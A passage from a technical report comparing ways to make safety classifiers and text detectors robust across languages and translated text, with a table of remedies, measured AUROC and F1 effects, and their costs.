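The *CREST* results allow a rough comparison between multilingual training and translating the input into English. The larger guard, which had multilingual training, scored an F1 of 0.818 on the original texts of IndicSafe, a safety collection in Indian languages, and 0.849 on their English translations, a gain of about three points.

| Remedy | What it can repair | Measured effect | Main cost |
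|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the input into English | Weakness in the text's language | Higher AUROC than classifiers without matching data in 13 of 16 languages | A translation for every text |
| Train on several languages | Weakness in the text's language | AUROC from 0.52–0.62 to 0.67–0.72 for hallucination detectors on capitals questions | Labelled or translated training texts |
| Train on round-trip texts | Reliance on wording that translation removes | AUROC from 0.907 to 0.939 on round-trip machine texts; little or no benefit for subjectivity, irony and stereotypes | Translating the training texts and checking their labels |
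| Set a threshold for each language | A shift in scores | Not measured separately | Labelled texts in every language |
| Train for equal outputs | Different outputs for the same content | Accuracy gains of 1 to 20 points with the best method, on question answering | Parallel texts and retraining |

The first two remedies would help little if a detector works well on native English and fails only on round-trip translated English, because the language itself is not the problem. Training on round-trip texts and training for equal outputs address that failure directly. Of these two, only training on round-trip texts has a measured benefit for detectors on such text, a gain of three points of AUROC.
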